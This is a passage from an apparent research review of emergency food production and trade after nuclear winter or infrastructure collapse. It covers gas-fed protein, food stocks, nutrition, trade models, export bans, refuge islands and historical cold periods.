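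Chemists can make fat without farms. Wartime Germany made "coal butter", and some soldiers reportedly ate up to 700 kcal of it a day. A modern process could make all of America's calories from about 7 percent of its natural gas, though nobody could live on fat alone. The process also needs glycerol, which the United States now gets as a by-product of making biodiesel from crops, so chemical companies would first have to switch to making glycerol from petroleum.

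### The United States without farming

Richards tests gas-fed protein in a scenario where every crop in the United States dies at once, nothing will grow outdoors again, and the country cannot fish, import food or use dead plants. The people are unharmed, and the power stations, pipelines, factories and roads all still work. The scenario is meant to test how severe a loss of farming an industrial country could survive, not to predict what will happen.

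American food stocks are lowest in September, just before the maize and soybean harvests. They would last 21 to 22 months if everyone ate 2,100 kcal a day, people ate all the edible crops instead of feeding some to animals, and consumers cut their waste from about 33 percent of food to 13 percent. The December stocks would last almost 70 months. In a milder disaster, extra fishing and sugar from wood might stretch the September stocks to 26 months. Live animals would add little, since farmers could slaughter enough to store perhaps 30 percent of the available meat before the remaining animals starved.

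Few countries store as much food as the United States. By a simpler count of stocks just before each harvest, the United States has 18 months' worth, China 20 and Indonesia 21. Russia has 9, Brazil 6, India, Pakistan and Bangladesh 4 each, and Nigeria 3.

Feeding all Americans on gas-fed bacteria would take about 73 million tonnes of them a year, allowing for waste. The country would need just over 700 plants, which would cost about $530 billion, or 1.9 percent of a year's economic output. They would use about 16 percent of the country's natural gas and 6 percent of its electricity. The equipment would take 53 percent of a year's stainless steel, slightly less than the country gets from recycling.

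The evidence that companies could make the other equipment in time is less direct. Richards compares the equipment's cost with the annual sales of firms that make similar things and finds that the sales are mostly larger. This shows that the industries are big enough, but not that they could quickly switch to making the particular tanks and centrifuges needed. Richards also cites a Ford parts factory that made 50,000 ventilators in five months during the COVID-19 pandemic. Ford already had that factory, whereas most of the protein plants would have to be built on empty sites.

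To estimate the construction time, Richards worked with engineers at Synonym Bio, a company that helps develop and finance biological factories. They asked American suppliers how long the main equipment would take to arrive and drew up a schedule for one plant. Richards then estimated how much shorter the schedule could be in an emergency.

| Schedule | First plant of its kind | After experience with a similar plant |
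|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | almost 50 months | about 42 months |
| Emergency | 28.8 months | 22.4 months |

If the disaster came in December, even the slowest of the four schedules would finish before the food ran out. If it came in September, the food would last 22 months, or 26 if people could also fish and make sugar from wood. None of the schedules fits within 22 months, and only the fastest fits within 26. The fastest requires experience of building such a plant, which the study's main scenario does not assume. Without that experience, the emergency schedule would finish almost seven months after the food ran out, or about three months after with fishing and wood sugar. Richards expects some of the emergency assumptions to prove unrealistic when hundreds of plants are being built at once.

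These numbers are less encouraging than the study's summary, according to which the country could probably build the plants in time. Body fat provides some extra margin. The average American adult weighs about 84 kilograms and could fall to about 53.5 before becoming underweight, which is equivalent to more than 100 days of food. But very hungry people would then have to finish several hundred chemical plants. Building one full-size plant and preparing standard designs beforehand would be much better than relying on that margin, and the experience would save about six months.

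ALLFED staff commented on drafts of the study, so it was not fully independent of ALLFED, but it is a useful check because it is more pessimistic. Synonym Bio's engineers estimated that a plant would cost about $753 million, three times the $251 million in Unibio's projection, which ALLFED had used. A general construction formula that ALLFED used gives a construction time of 24 months, while Pham and colleagues expect gas-fed protein after about one year. The longer schedules seem more credible for large quantities because they are based on suppliers' delivery times. A country with four months of food would need another source for at least a year and a half before its own plants could feed it.

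Richards wrote most of the study in late 2023 and edited it in early 2024. According to a note at the start, some data may be out of date, but the overall conclusions still hold. The stock figures are mostly for 2021, and harvests and exports change them every year.

The assumption that industry is intact matters more than the age of the data. It could hold after a volcanic eruption or the spread of a crop disease. It would not hold in the United States after a war with Russia, which would cut the country's industrial output by about 58 percent, by the estimate described earlier. In a nuclear winter, the calculation is therefore more relevant to countries outside the war that have plenty of gas and a large engineering industry. These countries would also have some harvest left, so they could manage with fewer plants.

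### Food from leaves

Leaf concentrate could feed people in the months after food stocks run out and before large-scale production starts elsewhere. To make it, people grind green leaves, press out the juice, heat it until the protein clots, and skim off the solids. This takes only a grinder, a cloth and a fire. Sudden cold would kill huge numbers of trees while their leaves were still green, and those leaves contain more nutrients than leaves shed in autumn.

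*Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods* (Pearce, Khaksari and Denkenberger, 2019) reports that leaf concentrate contains about 8 percent of the leaf's dry matter, and less when people make it without industrial equipment. Half a kilogram of dry concentrate would therefore take more than 6 kilograms of dry leaves.

The larger problem is that the concentrate may be poisonous. Pearce and colleagues made concentrate from red maple, the most common tree in the United States, and separated its chemicals in an instrument that identifies them by mass. They detected thousands of compounds and compared the ones they could identify with a European database of toxic substances found in food, which contained eight of them. Most of the eight are harmless in ordinary amounts, including citric acid and two amino acids found in normal food. The main concern is coumarin, which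 can damage the liver and which the United States banned as a food additive in 1954.

The team concluded that red maple is still a candidate because the chemicals are dangerous only in large amounts, but a person who lived on leaves would eat large amounts. The screening did not establish a safe daily portion, and it could miss poisons that are absent from the database. Nobody in the study ate the concentrate, and red maple leaves are known to poison horses. The United States has more than 800 species of tree, and the test shows how researchers could search them for edible leaves more than it shows that people could live on leaves. Pham and colleagues left leaf concentrate out of the diets they designed, partly because of doubts about its cost and the calories it could supply.

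### Nutrition

A food can supply enough calories and still make people ill. Richards compared the nutrients in 2,100 kcal of Unibio's protein powder with their recommended intakes. That much powder contains 381 grams of protein, about twice what a 53.5-kilogram adult can tolerate for long. Some Inuit men traditionally ate nearly as much protein, but it made up a smaller share of a larger diet. The same amount of powder contains 49 milligrams of copper, five times the recommended limit. One review argues that this much copper is safe, but a man who took 30 milligrams a day reportedly needed a liver transplant.

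The same diet has too little vitamin A, vitamin E, fiber and essential fats, and apparently no vitamin C. Sugar from wood could make up about a third of it, which would reduce the excess protein and copper, but more sugar than that would leave people short of fat. About 290 kcal a day of a fungus like the one in Quorn would supply enough omega-3 fat. Producers might also choose other bacteria, since some strains contain more fat or far less copper. Richards thinks a complete diet is possible but may take longer to develop than a supply of bulk calories.

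Mixed diets look much better. Pham and colleagues combined the foods they expected to be available at each stage of a nuclear winter into an optimistic and a pessimistic diet. They found no deficiency that would necessarily kill people, provided the response was effective. Vitamins D, E and K were the hardest to supply. Sunlight would not be a reliable source of vitamin D, because ultraviolet light would be too weak at first and dangerously strong later. Most vitamin D supplements are made from sheep's wool.

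Ordinary farming still supplies most of the calories in these diets. The pessimistic version for the last stage, when greenhouses have failed, includes 1,150 kcal of potatoes, wheat, barley and rapeseed oil, and 300 kcal of milk and beef fat. Gas-fed bacteria and wood sugar provide 425 kcal, and seaweed and spirulina (an edible microbe grown in ponds) provide 225 kcal. If those relocated crops also failed, the diet would lose more than half of its calories.

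The worst diet would come in the first months, if governments and traders failed to share out the grain stocks. People might then live mainly on potatoes, sugar, fish and slaughtered cattle, with a dangerous excess of protein and too little essential fat. A diet based on American stocks of maize, soybeans and wheat would be fairly complete by comparison. It would lack vitamins A, B5, B12 and E, but about 40 grams of beef a day would supply the B12.

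Vitamin tablets could fill many of the gaps, and factories already make enough of several vitamins. But those factories would have to keep running and exporting, and China makes about 80 percent of the world's vitamin C. The poor would probably have the least varied diets. A 2025 study of cheap ways to meet nutritional needs in low-income countries, which ALLFED summarizes, found likely shortages of calcium, iodine and vitamin B12. Governments could reduce these shortages by adding nutrients to staple foods.

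These diets have not been tested on people. Pham and colleagues use a standard of 2,100 kcal a day for a 62-kilogram person, which is too little for most adult men and ignores the special needs of infants and pregnant women. Researchers could test some of the mixtures on volunteers now, at least for a few months, and look for problems with digestion and acceptance that nutrient tables would not reveal.

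### Which foods depend on electricity

Wood sugar production, gas-fed protein production and mass greenhouse construction would all fail if infrastructure were lost, though farmers would have little need for greenhouses in normal sunlight. Seaweed is the most adaptable of the newer foods because people can grow it by hand and can dry more of it outdoors in ordinary weather. Survivors could also grow oyster mushrooms on logs without power, but feeding one person for a year would take 5 to 10 tonnes of wood.

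| Food | Evidence so far | Sunlight lost, industry working | Electricity and industry lost, normal sunlight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relocated cold-tolerant crops | Commercial in normal weather; simulated for nuclear winter | Works where seed, fertilizer and advice arrive in time | Unnecessary; farmers grow their usual crops at lower yields |
| Simple greenhouses | Commercial for vegetables; calculated for staple crops | Works where enough light remains; plastic film limits the speed | New construction fails without film |
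| Seaweed | Commercial on a much smaller scale; one growth simulation | Works in the tropics; most areas need fuel for drying | Partly works near coasts, by hand and with air drying |
| Sugar from wood | Limited commercial production; factory conversion calculated | Works in converted factories | Fails |
| Protein from natural gas | Commercial as animal feed; mass production for people calculated | Works, but probably takes about two years or more to reach full scale | Fails |
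| Leaf concentrate | Laboratory screening of one tree species | Possible stopgap, if safe | Possible by hand in small amounts, if safe |

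## Whole-system and trade models: whether the food would reach people

Each emergency food has its own starting date, cost and output. To find out whether these foods could keep people alive, researchers have to combine them month by month with ordinary harvests, stored grain and livestock, and then work out who would get the food. The fullest attempt is *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, by Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024). They conclude that the world could produce enough for everyone after a war that put 150 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, but only if countries kept trading food and quickly adopted a long list of measures. ALLFED paid for the study and 11 of the 12 authors list it as an affiliation, though anyone can download the code and check it.

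### How the model allocates food

The model covers the 120 months after a war in May. It takes each country's crop and pasture losses from the simulations by Xia's team, which produced the estimate of 5.3 billion people without enough food. A program then searches for the plan of eating, storing and slaughtering that makes the worst month as good as possible:

maximize the lowest monthly value of (calories people eat) ÷ (calories they need at 2,100 kcal a day)

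The program uses linear optimization, a standard method for finding the best plan when all the limits are simple sums and proportions. It calculates how much stored grain to release each month, when to eat the meat from slaughtered animals, and whether to harvest seaweed or let it grow.

Suppose harvests meet 30 percent of a country's food needs for four years, and its stores hold enough food for one year. If everyone ate normally, the stores would run out after about 17 months, and harvests would then feed only 30 percent of people. If the country spread the stores over all four years, it could feed 55 percent of people the whole time.

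Rivers and colleagues start with food stocks of 1.5 billion tonnes, enough to feed the world for 12 months. FAO's forecast implies only about six months' worth, but it covers only cereals at the end of the season. Rivers and colleagues also count sugar, oilseeds and vegetable oil, and they estimate stocks in May. They assume that people could use all of this food, including the buffer that traders normally carry into the next year.

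If trade stops, the program runs separately for each country. If trade continues, it runs once for the whole world, as if all the food were in one warehouse. The result is the share of people who could receive 2,100 kcal a day in the worst month if everyone else received nothing. The team regards this as an upper bound on the share who would survive the famine.

### What each measure adds

| Measures in place (each row includes those above) | People fed without food trade | People fed with food trade |
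|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | – |
| Less waste; biofuel stops after 6 months and edible animal feed after 12 | 29% | 52% |
| Rationing of stocks and meat for the coldest years | 37% | – |
| People fed before animals and biofuel plants | 51% | 69% |
| Resilient foods | 68% | 109% |

The 15 percent in the first row is the result when governments do almost nothing. Each country secures food for a tenth of its people, then supplies its livestock and biofuel plants as usual, then gives the remainder to everyone else. Much of the gain in the second row comes from rising prices. The team assumes that food prices triple, which cuts waste from 24–29 percent of production to 6–10 percent.

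Feeding people first means that farmers give animals no grain that people could eat in any month when people would otherwise not have enough food, and that they stop breeding all livestock except dairy animals. The team warns that this may not happen without legislation prepared in advance, because farmers might not find it profitable to cut feed within the first 6 to 12 months.

Each resilient food alone raises the no-trade result by 2 to 6 percentage points. Gas-fed protein and sugar from wood help most outside the tropics, where the ground freezes, while relocated crops, seaweed and greenhouses help most in the tropics. All of them depend on food stocks lasting until the new foods are available. Without rationing, resilient foods together add 11 points instead of 17. Nigeria gains little from them without trade because its stores are small and its harvest comes late, so people starve in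 the first six months.

Trade and resilient foods help much more when combined. Resilient foods add 17 points without trade and 40 with it, because a country that can already feed itself has no use for extra food unless it can sell it. A coastal country, for example, could soon grow more seaweed than its people can safely eat.

One part of the model agrees well with independent work. Rivers and colleagues found that ending food trade would leave the world meeting 94 percent of its food needs, given the normal harvests of 2020 and the same conservation measures. Kaye and colleagues found 93 percent using different methods.

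Xia's worst case leaves about 19 percent of people with enough food. When Rivers's team copied its main assumptions (no trade, and continued feeding of animals), their model gave similar values. Both studies use the same simulated harvests, so the difference between 19 percent and 109 percent comes almost entirely from what people do after the war. The shared harvests also mean that neither study checks the other's climate or crop results, and that an error in the soot estimate would affect both.

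### The assumptions behind the 109 percent

A supply of 109 percent of need is about 2,290 kcal per person per day. If a little over 8 percent of that food spoiled, burned or didn't get to where it was needed, there would no longer be enough for everyone. Several of the assumptions behind the estimate each account for more than 8 percent of the supply.

Relocated crops supply about 350 kcal of the daily total during the first 53 months. Without them, the result would fall to roughly 92 percent, and some 650 million people would have no food. The estimate comes from a single run of a crop model, in which relocation raises the harvest in the coldest year from 11 to 17 percent of normal. The team applied the same rule to every country. It also assumed 100 kilograms of nitrogen fertilizer on each hectare, so the estimate depends on factories continuing to make fertilizer and ships continuing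 to carry it.

The relocation plan would increase potatoes' share of food cropland about eightfold, from 1.7 percent to 14 percent, and its benefits begin after ten months. Because potatoes yield only about ten times their seed, farmers would have to save more than four-fifths of a normal year's crop for planting. The first harvest after the war would be much smaller than normal, so expanding this much in one season looks impossible. Wheat and rapeseed multiply faster and could take some of the land.

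The seaweed estimate has a similar problem. Farms would expand by 63,000 square kilometers a month, using about 300 times as much synthetic rope as the world made for the purpose in 2016. Rivers and colleagues point out that existing polymer production could supply the material, but people would still have to build the machines that twist it into rope. The team expects all these expansions to require $30 million to $300 million of research and pilot projects before the war.

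The program also calculates how much grain people eat in the first month using complete information about the next ten years, whereas a real government might not know for months whether it faced 30 Tg of soot or 150. In *Calculating equilibrium cereal prices during a multi-year productivity shock*, Hinge, Gajewski and colleagues (2026) modeled a grain market in which people form expectations about the coming harvests. Misjudging the shock in either direction made its effects worse, and too much optimism did more harm than too much pessimism. Early, honest forecasts from climate scientists could therefore save a great deal of food.

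Finally, the model assumes that industry is undamaged. It predates the same research program's estimate that a US–Russian war would cut the world's industrial output by 20 percent or more. The 109 percent figure therefore describes the aftermath of a huge volcanic eruption better than that of a nuclear war.

The model's result is too low in some respects because it leaves out mushrooms, insects, leaf protein and new cropland. It also assumes that two months' worth of food is always unavailable because it is being transported or processed, which the team considers too much. But these choices matter much less than the assumption that countries would pool their food.

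### How much trade would remain

Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025), in *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, examine what would happen to existing trade routes. They used FAO's 2022 data to build a network of wheat, maize, rice and soybean flows between countries, tracing re-exported grain back to the country that grew it. Then they reduced each country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest, so a country that lost 30 percent of its wheat would export 30 percent less to every customer. They assumed that countries would not find new suppliers or ban exports.

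They applied this rule to the third year after a war that put 37 Tg of soot into the stratosphere, and to the later years of an infrastructure loss, when farmers have used up their fuel and fertilizer. The median fall in wheat yields is similar in both cases, so comparing them shows how much the location of the losses matters.

| Crop | Imports after infrastructure loss | Imports after sunlight loss (37 Tg) |
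|---|---|---|
| Wheat | Most countries lose 20–30%; some in Africa and Europe lose 40–60% | Very uneven; some countries lose everything |
| Rice | Most lose 20–30% | Most lose 30–50% |
| Maize | Losses spread evenly over the world | Nearly all northern countries lose most or all |
| Soybeans | Most lose 20–40% | Heavy losses except for customers of Brazil |

Sunlight loss damages trade more because the main wheat exporters are in cold places. Russia, Canada, Ukraine and the United States would have little to sell, and Norway and Mongolia could lose all of their wheat imports. China, Turkey, Indonesia and Egypt would lose the most in tonnes. Turkey would lose about 8 million tonnes a year, enough to feed about 36 million people. Rice holds up better because India, the largest exporter, stays fairly warm and uses relatively little fertilizer.

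Australia would be the last major wheat exporter. It has recently exported about 20 to 30 million tonnes a year, enough to feed only 90 to 140 million people, and Jehn and colleagues expect Australia's harvest to shrink.

Import losses grow with the amount of soot. At 5 Tg, some countries already lose half their maize imports, and at 16 Tg, many lose between 40 percent and nearly all of their imports of every crop. At 150 Tg, imports almost cease for most countries. Removing the warring countries from the trade network changes little, because the cold has already ended most of their exports. If sunlight and industry fail together, many countries lose 70 to 100 percent of their imports.

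Jehn and colleagues describe their results as the least change to expect, because export bans would make things worse. That is probably right for countries that eat most of what they grow. A country that harvests 100 tonnes, eats 70 and exports 30 would have nothing left to export after losing 30 percent of its crop, but in the model it still exports 21. However, a country that feeds most of its grain to animals could slaughter them and export more grain than the model predicts. The United States, where people eat less than a quarter of the crop calories directly, could do this after a small war or a loss of infrastructure.

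The percentages look far too low for infrastructure loss, because the model changes only the harvests, while trucks, trains, port cranes and ships would also lack fuel. The paper mentions converting ships to sail and running engines on gas from wood, but a country 2,000 kilometers from the nearest surplus could hardly rely on either in the first year.

These results imply that countries in the 109 percent case would have to set up a new trade, mostly from the tropics and the Southern Hemisphere to the north. Today's trade would largely disappear in a severe nuclear winter, even if every government wanted to keep it, because the exporters would have no grain. The world's ships could carry the total quantity needed. Feeding the roughly 32 percent of people who would go unfed without trade would take about 580 million tonnes of grain a year, slightly more than the world's present trade in cereals.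 The difficulty is the routes and ports, since a terminal in Louisiana that loads grain onto ships is not equipped to unload it and send it inland. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, importers found it hard to change suppliers at short notice without a plan or suitable infrastructure.

### Export bans

Governments have restricted food exports under far less strain than a global catastrophe would cause. *The Largest Crop Production Shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) finds that world crop production has seldom fallen by more than 5 percent in a year since 1961. During the rice crisis of 2007–08, the world's rice harvest was growing. But as wheat and fuel prices rose, India and Vietnam, two of the largest rice exporters, restricted exports to protect their own consumers. Other countries followed, and importers such as the Philippines bought heavily because they feared the situation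 would get worse. The world price of rice roughly tripled in about six months.

The economists Will Martin and Kym Anderson attribute about 45 percent of the rise in rice prices to governments' attempts to shield their own markets (*Export Restrictions and Price Insulation During Commodity Price Booms*, 2012). Each export ban made sense for the country that imposed it, but it made the shortage worse for everyone else and gave the next exporter a reason to follow. Governments restricted exports again in early 2020 because of COVID-19 and in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

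*Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine* treats widespread export bans as likely. Rivers and colleagues think a few large exporters could set off a cascade of them, and that most food trade might stop unless countries had made agreements beforehand. On that view, the 68 percent result is closer to what would happen without preparation, and even that depends on the resilient foods arriving.

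The same episodes give some reason for hope. Rice prices began to fall in May 2008 after Japan indicated that it would sell some of its stockpile abroad, before it had shipped any. Most trade in other foods continued, and the bans were temporary. Baum, Laber and colleagues (2024) report in *Adaptive Shock Compensation in the Multi-layer Network of Global Food Production and Trade* that a quarter of the 77 countries in an FAO survey took steps in 2008 to increase their food supply. They also warn that a country trying to cover its own losses can pass the shortage on to others.

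A country that can produce more food is more likely to export it, so preparing resilient foods might also help to keep trade open. Countries with a surplus would still need fuel, fertilizer and spare parts, and could trade grain for them. But the exporters that restricted sales during the 2008 food price crisis knew that another normal harvest was a few months away. After a nuclear war they would expect several years of failed harvests, which would give them a much stronger reason to keep their food.

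### Ports and straits

Even countries willing to export food need open routes to ship it. *Chokepoints and Vulnerabilities in Global Food Trade* (2017), by Rob Bailey and Laura Wellesley of the London policy institute Chatham House, identifies 14 straits, canals, ports and inland routes on which the trade depends. About a fifth of the world's wheat exports pass through the Turkish Straits, and more than a quarter of its soybean exports pass through the Strait of Malacca. All of the 14 except the Strait of Gibraltar had been closed or interrupted in the 15 years before the report.

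Chan, Dal Prá and colleagues (2025), in *Resilience Reconsidered*, argue that even in a limited nuclear war the combatants could attack ports and chokepoints, which would cut off medicine, fuel and fertilizer as well as food. A single warhead on a port that ships a tenth of a country's grain would have little effect on the climate, but could cause hunger on another continent. Some chokepoints also lie near volcanoes, so an eruption could both close them and reduce sunlight.

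In a severe nuclear winter, closing the Turkish Straits would reduce food supplies less than it would today, because the grain shipped through them comes mainly from the Black Sea region, where the wheat harvest would have failed. The ports of Brazil, Argentina and Australia would matter more. Sea ice would spread toward the equator and could close some of the ports that receive grain. Cheryl Harrison and colleagues found in *A New Ocean State After Nuclear War* (2022) that it could block Tianjin, Copenhagen and Saint Petersburg.

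Jehn and colleagues describe a proposal for countries to agree with the United Nations and the World Food Programme on emergency food corridors, with alternative routes in case a chokepoint closes. Such agreements would cost little and could also help in smaller crises. But nobody has yet modeled how much food could travel through the ports that remained after a particular war.

### Prices and poor countries

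In the one-warehouse model, food goes to whoever is hungry, even if they couldn't afford it in a market. In Hinge and colleagues' grain-market model, higher prices lead farmers to plant more and consumers to use less, which leaves more to eat than earlier estimates suggested. But cereal prices rise more than tenfold in several of their scenarios. At $250 a tonne, a day's calories in grain cost about 15 cents, so a tenfold rise would bring that to $1.50.

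That exceeds the whole daily food budget in *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* (Asal, García Martínez and colleagues, 2025), a study of low-income regions. The study looked for combinations of foods, available after a loss of sunlight, that would give a person enough energy for less than $1 a day with as little malnutrition as possible. None of the diets was balanced. Those for the first period were severely short of vitamins A, B3, B5, C, D and E, and of calcium, zinc, iodine and selenium. Later diets still lacked zinc and selenium, and had too little vitamin B12, D, E and K.

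An earlier study with the same title, by Pham and colleagues, reached a more hopeful result, but it assumed an effective response and did not limit diets to what the poorest could afford. Seaweed and single-cell protein contain many of the missing nutrients, but people could not eat enough of either unless it was extensively processed.

Asal and colleagues conclude that after a severe loss of sunlight, low-income countries would need a great deal of food aid as well as trade to prevent widespread starvation. The aid would have to come from richer countries that were short of food themselves. The alternative is for poor countries to prepare to produce their own food, and seaweed and relocated crops suit this much better than factory foods. A country such as Nigeria or Indonesia could grow seaweed by hand, but would need rope, seed and trained people ready before its food stores ran out.

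Poor farmers would also suffer from rising input prices. The Salata Institute's *What war and climate change mean for staple food prices* explains that American farmers use so much fertilizer that cutting back a little barely affects their yields, while farmers in parts of Africa use so little that a small cut can cause large losses. This partly conflicts with the estimate by Moersdorf and colleagues that Africa would lose the least if farm inputs disappeared. Farmers who use no fertilizer would not be affected by losing it, but those who use a little might be hurt badly by a price rise that American farmers could absorb.

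### New Zealand, Australia and the far south

Some southern countries could feed themselves even with 150 Tg of soot in the atmosphere. The ocean keeps them warmer, they have few people relative to their farmland, and they are far from the likely targets. *Food security in Argentina* names New Zealand and Australia as having better conditions for survival. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson (2023), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sunlight-reducing catastrophes*, add Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu.

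New Zealand is the best-studied case. Wilson, Ben Payne and Boyd (2023), in *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production*, calculated which frost-resistant crops could feed the whole country on the least land. The best combination was wheat with some carrots. But New Zealand grows few frost-resistant crops, because most of its farmland is pasture. Present production of these crops would fall 26 percent short of the population's needs even in normal weather, and 71 percent short in a severe nuclear winter that cut yields by 61 percent.

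These figures don't mean that New Zealand would starve. The country exports most of its milk and meat, and cows on cold pasture would still give some milk. Farmers could also plow up grassland for wheat, since more land is suitable for it than they now plant. They would need enough wheat seed already in the country, and machines to sow and harvest the crop.

Those machines run on refined fuel, and New Zealand has imported all of its supply since it closed its only oil refinery in 2022. *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production* (Boyd, Sam Ragnarsson and colleagues, 2024) found that stored diesel would last weeks at normal use and months under strict rationing. Yet growing enough wheat for everyone would take as little as 5.4 million liters of diesel a year in a normal climate, about a liter per person. Potatoes would take 12.3 million liters and dairy farming 38.7 million.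 If yields fell by 61 percent, the wheat would need about 14 million liters, still a very small part of what the country burns now.

So New Zealand could probably grow its food with stored fuel if the government reserved enough for farms in the first days, before motorists and trucking firms used it up. For later years, the team proposes making biodiesel from canola (a kind of rapeseed), which would take little land but require a refinery. Trucks, food factories and fishing boats would also need fuel. Boyd and Wilson worry more generally that an isolated New Zealand would run short of energy and manufactured parts, and that its society could break down despite having spare farmland.

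The studies by Wilson and Boyd are a useful check on ALLFED's work because a different group did them, and they are specific enough for a government to act on. But New Zealand has only about 5 million people and Australia about 28 million, so their survival would do more for the chance of eventual recovery than for the number of people alive after the famine.

### What the models leave out

None of these models includes continued fighting, hoarding, mass migration or the breakdown of government, all of which Rivers and colleagues name as gaps. Some of these could either increase or reduce hunger. Families that hoard grain in the first year raise prices for everyone else, but they may also save food for the coldest years, as rationing is meant to do. Migrants could overwhelm the countries that receive them, or they could reduce hunger by moving to where the food is if export bans keep it from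 reaching them.

The omissions matter most for medium-sized wars. Chan and colleagues estimate that expected deaths peak for wars with 250 to 550 detonations, presumably because such wars are more likely than an all-out exchange and still large enough to cause famine. After a war of that size, the world could still have enough calories to feed everyone, so deaths would depend heavily on export bans, food prices and ports. Most modeling of emergency foods has instead focused on larger wars that would release 150 Tg of soot.

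According to *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, researchers know that doing nothing would bring widespread famine and that a fast, large response could prevent it, but they have not studied what makes either outcome more likely. Existing methods could answer some of this question. Researchers could build a model in which each government has its own food stocks, forecast and fear of unrest, and decides every month whether to export. They could then test the model against the export restrictions of 2008 and 2022. It would at least show which agreements could stop export bans from spreading.

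How government would function is harder to model, and the results without trade depend on it most. In the 51 percent case, officials ration grain for years, keep it from farmers who want it for their animals, and deliver full meals to half the population while the other half gets nothing. A government could hardly guard its stores and trucks for long then, and if it lost them, rationing would end and far fewer than 51 percent might eat. The results with trade and resilient foods are easier to believe in this one respect, because a government that can promise everyone a meal is more likely to keep control of the grain.

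## Historical cases: cold years, lost farm inputs and collapsed states

Historical records provide some evidence of how governments, farmers and neighbors behave during years of shortage, though no recorded disaster was as severe as the worst ones researchers have modeled. Volcanic eruptions have dimmed the sun for a year or more, and Cuba and North Korea lost much of their imported fuel in the 1990s. Archaeologists have estimated how long early societies took to develop cities and states, which gives a very rough idea of how long rebuilding might take.

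### Tambora, 1815

In April 1815 Mount Tambora, in what is now Indonesia, produced the largest eruption on record. The following year was Europe's "year without a summer", and famine struck parts of Europe, India and China. Eight studies put the peak cooling over land at 0.9 to 1.3°C, though one simulation gives 1.9°C. The 5 Tg nuclear war would cool the whole planet by 1.8°C, and the land by more. Tambora's cooling was therefore probably at most half as severe, and the worst of it passed sooner.

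Wilson, Valler and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands*, searched for records from 31 large islands. All 29 islands with any data had unusual weather. Only 12 had evidence about harvests or food prices, and 8 of those suffered damage, including Iceland, Cuba and Tasmania. People definitely went hungry in Great Britain, Ireland, Iceland and Newfoundland. All of these except Iceland had food riots or demonstrations, and the death rate rose in Ireland.

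The amount of cooling does not fully explain who went hungry. Honshū, Japan's main island, was about 0.9°C colder than normal in 1816, but its records show no harvest damage or hunger. Ireland, where people did go hungry, was only 0.7°C colder. Wilson and colleagues note that famine also depends on whether people can afford food and whether authorities hand it out, as some did in Europe in 1817. Trade in rice may have protected parts of Japan in other bad years. This fits the models of the 5 Tg war, in which hunger depends mainly on who gets the food.

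The study also supports the idea that southern islands could serve as refuges. In 1816 the islands cooled by an average of 0.39°C, compared with 0.57°C at points 1,000 kilometers inland at the same latitudes, and southern islands cooled about half as much as northern ones. But these temperatures come from a climate model corrected with old records and tree rings, and almost half the islands had no local data to correct it. New Zealand has no harvest records from the time. Soot from burning cities would also differ from volcanic haze, including in how long it stayed in the stratosphere and how much ozone it destroyed.

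### The cold period from AD 536

A longer cold period began in AD 536 with the first of three large eruptions; the others followed in 540 and 547. Temperatures in the Northern Hemisphere fell by 1 to 2°C and stayed low for more than a decade. By one count, 13 of the 20 coldest summers of the past two thousand years came in this period. The loss of sunlight was close to what models predict for the 5 Tg war, a regional war with about 100 small nuclear weapons. The sixth century is a fairly good match for that case, but its cooling was far milder than a 150 Tg war would cause.

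In 2021 the anthropologist Peter Peregrine used this period to study why some societies stayed intact while their neighbors collapsed. He chose 20 societies across the Northern Hemisphere, 12 of them from Seshat, a database that records features of past societies in a standard form. For each, he compared roughly the 20 years before 536 with the 20 years after. He scored change as none, some or much in six areas: population, famine and disease, conflict, village organization, regional organization, and communal ritual. He counted societies with low total scores as resilient.

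Peregrine also rated how widely leaders shared power, by averaging five scores. The scale runs from societies like the Classic Maya, whose rulers had themselves named and glorified on carved stones, to those that shared power most widely, like Teotihuacan in Mexico, where archaeologists cannot clearly identify any rulers.

Societies with broader political participation changed less. The correlation was 0.465, so participation accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the change scores. With only 20 cases, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.75. Of the individual measures, only conflict had a statistically significant link with participation. When Peregrine controlled for the number of levels of government in each society, four of the other measures became significant and conflict no longer was.

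The dating is also imprecise. The evidence for some societies comes from anywhere within a century of 536, so it may reflect changes that began before the eruptions or the plague that reached the Mediterranean in 541. Every large change also worsens a society's score, even one that saved lives. A society whose people left failing fields and settled somewhere better would score badly even if they all had enough to eat.

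Local weather may explain some of the differences. According to the University of Arizona's *Positive Societal Response to Past Climate Variability Sets an Example for Today*, winters in the eastern Mediterranean became wetter from the fifth century onward. The Max Planck Society's *Learning from past climate changes*, an account of the same research, adds that rural settlements in Syria expanded during the cold period. Farmers there may have prospered because it rained more, regardless of their politics.

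The harm is just as hard to trace. EARTH Magazine's *Late Antique Little Ice Age underpinned unrest and upheaval* lists disasters that researchers have linked to the cold, including the fall of the Sasanian Empire in Persia. It quotes the historian John Haldon, who thinks the cold helped cause such changes. But that empire fell in 651, more than a century after the first eruption. The sixth century shows that a decade of moderate cold need not end farming or organized society across a hemisphere. Peregrine's result is a reason to study political participation further, but it is too weak to predict which modern countries would cope.

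### Cuba and North Korea in the 1990s

Cuba and North Korea both depended on cheap Soviet oil and lost it when the Soviet Union broke up. Friedrichs (2010), in *Global energy crunch*, cites a CIA estimate that Cuba's fuel imports fell by 71 percent between 1989 and 1993. Williams, Von Hippel and Hayes (2000), in *Fuel and Famine*, put North Korea's oil imports in 1996 at about 40 percent of their 1990 level. Resilience's *Peak oil futures* also reports that each country lost more than half its oil. The Cuban shock may have been smaller, because another US government estimate puts the fall in the country's petroleum and electricity use at only 20 percent by 1992.

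North Korea had little good farmland, so its farms relied on large amounts of fertilizer, electric irrigation pumps and diesel tractors. Its factories made fertilizer from coal, which arrived by rail, and the railways needed electricity, much of it from coal. As fuel and spare parts ran short, each shortage made the others worse. Farms ended up with 20 to 30 percent of their usual fertilizer and three-quarters of the irrigation water they needed, and tractor use fell by 70 to 80 percent. Floods in 1995 and 1996 and a drought in 1997 did further damage.

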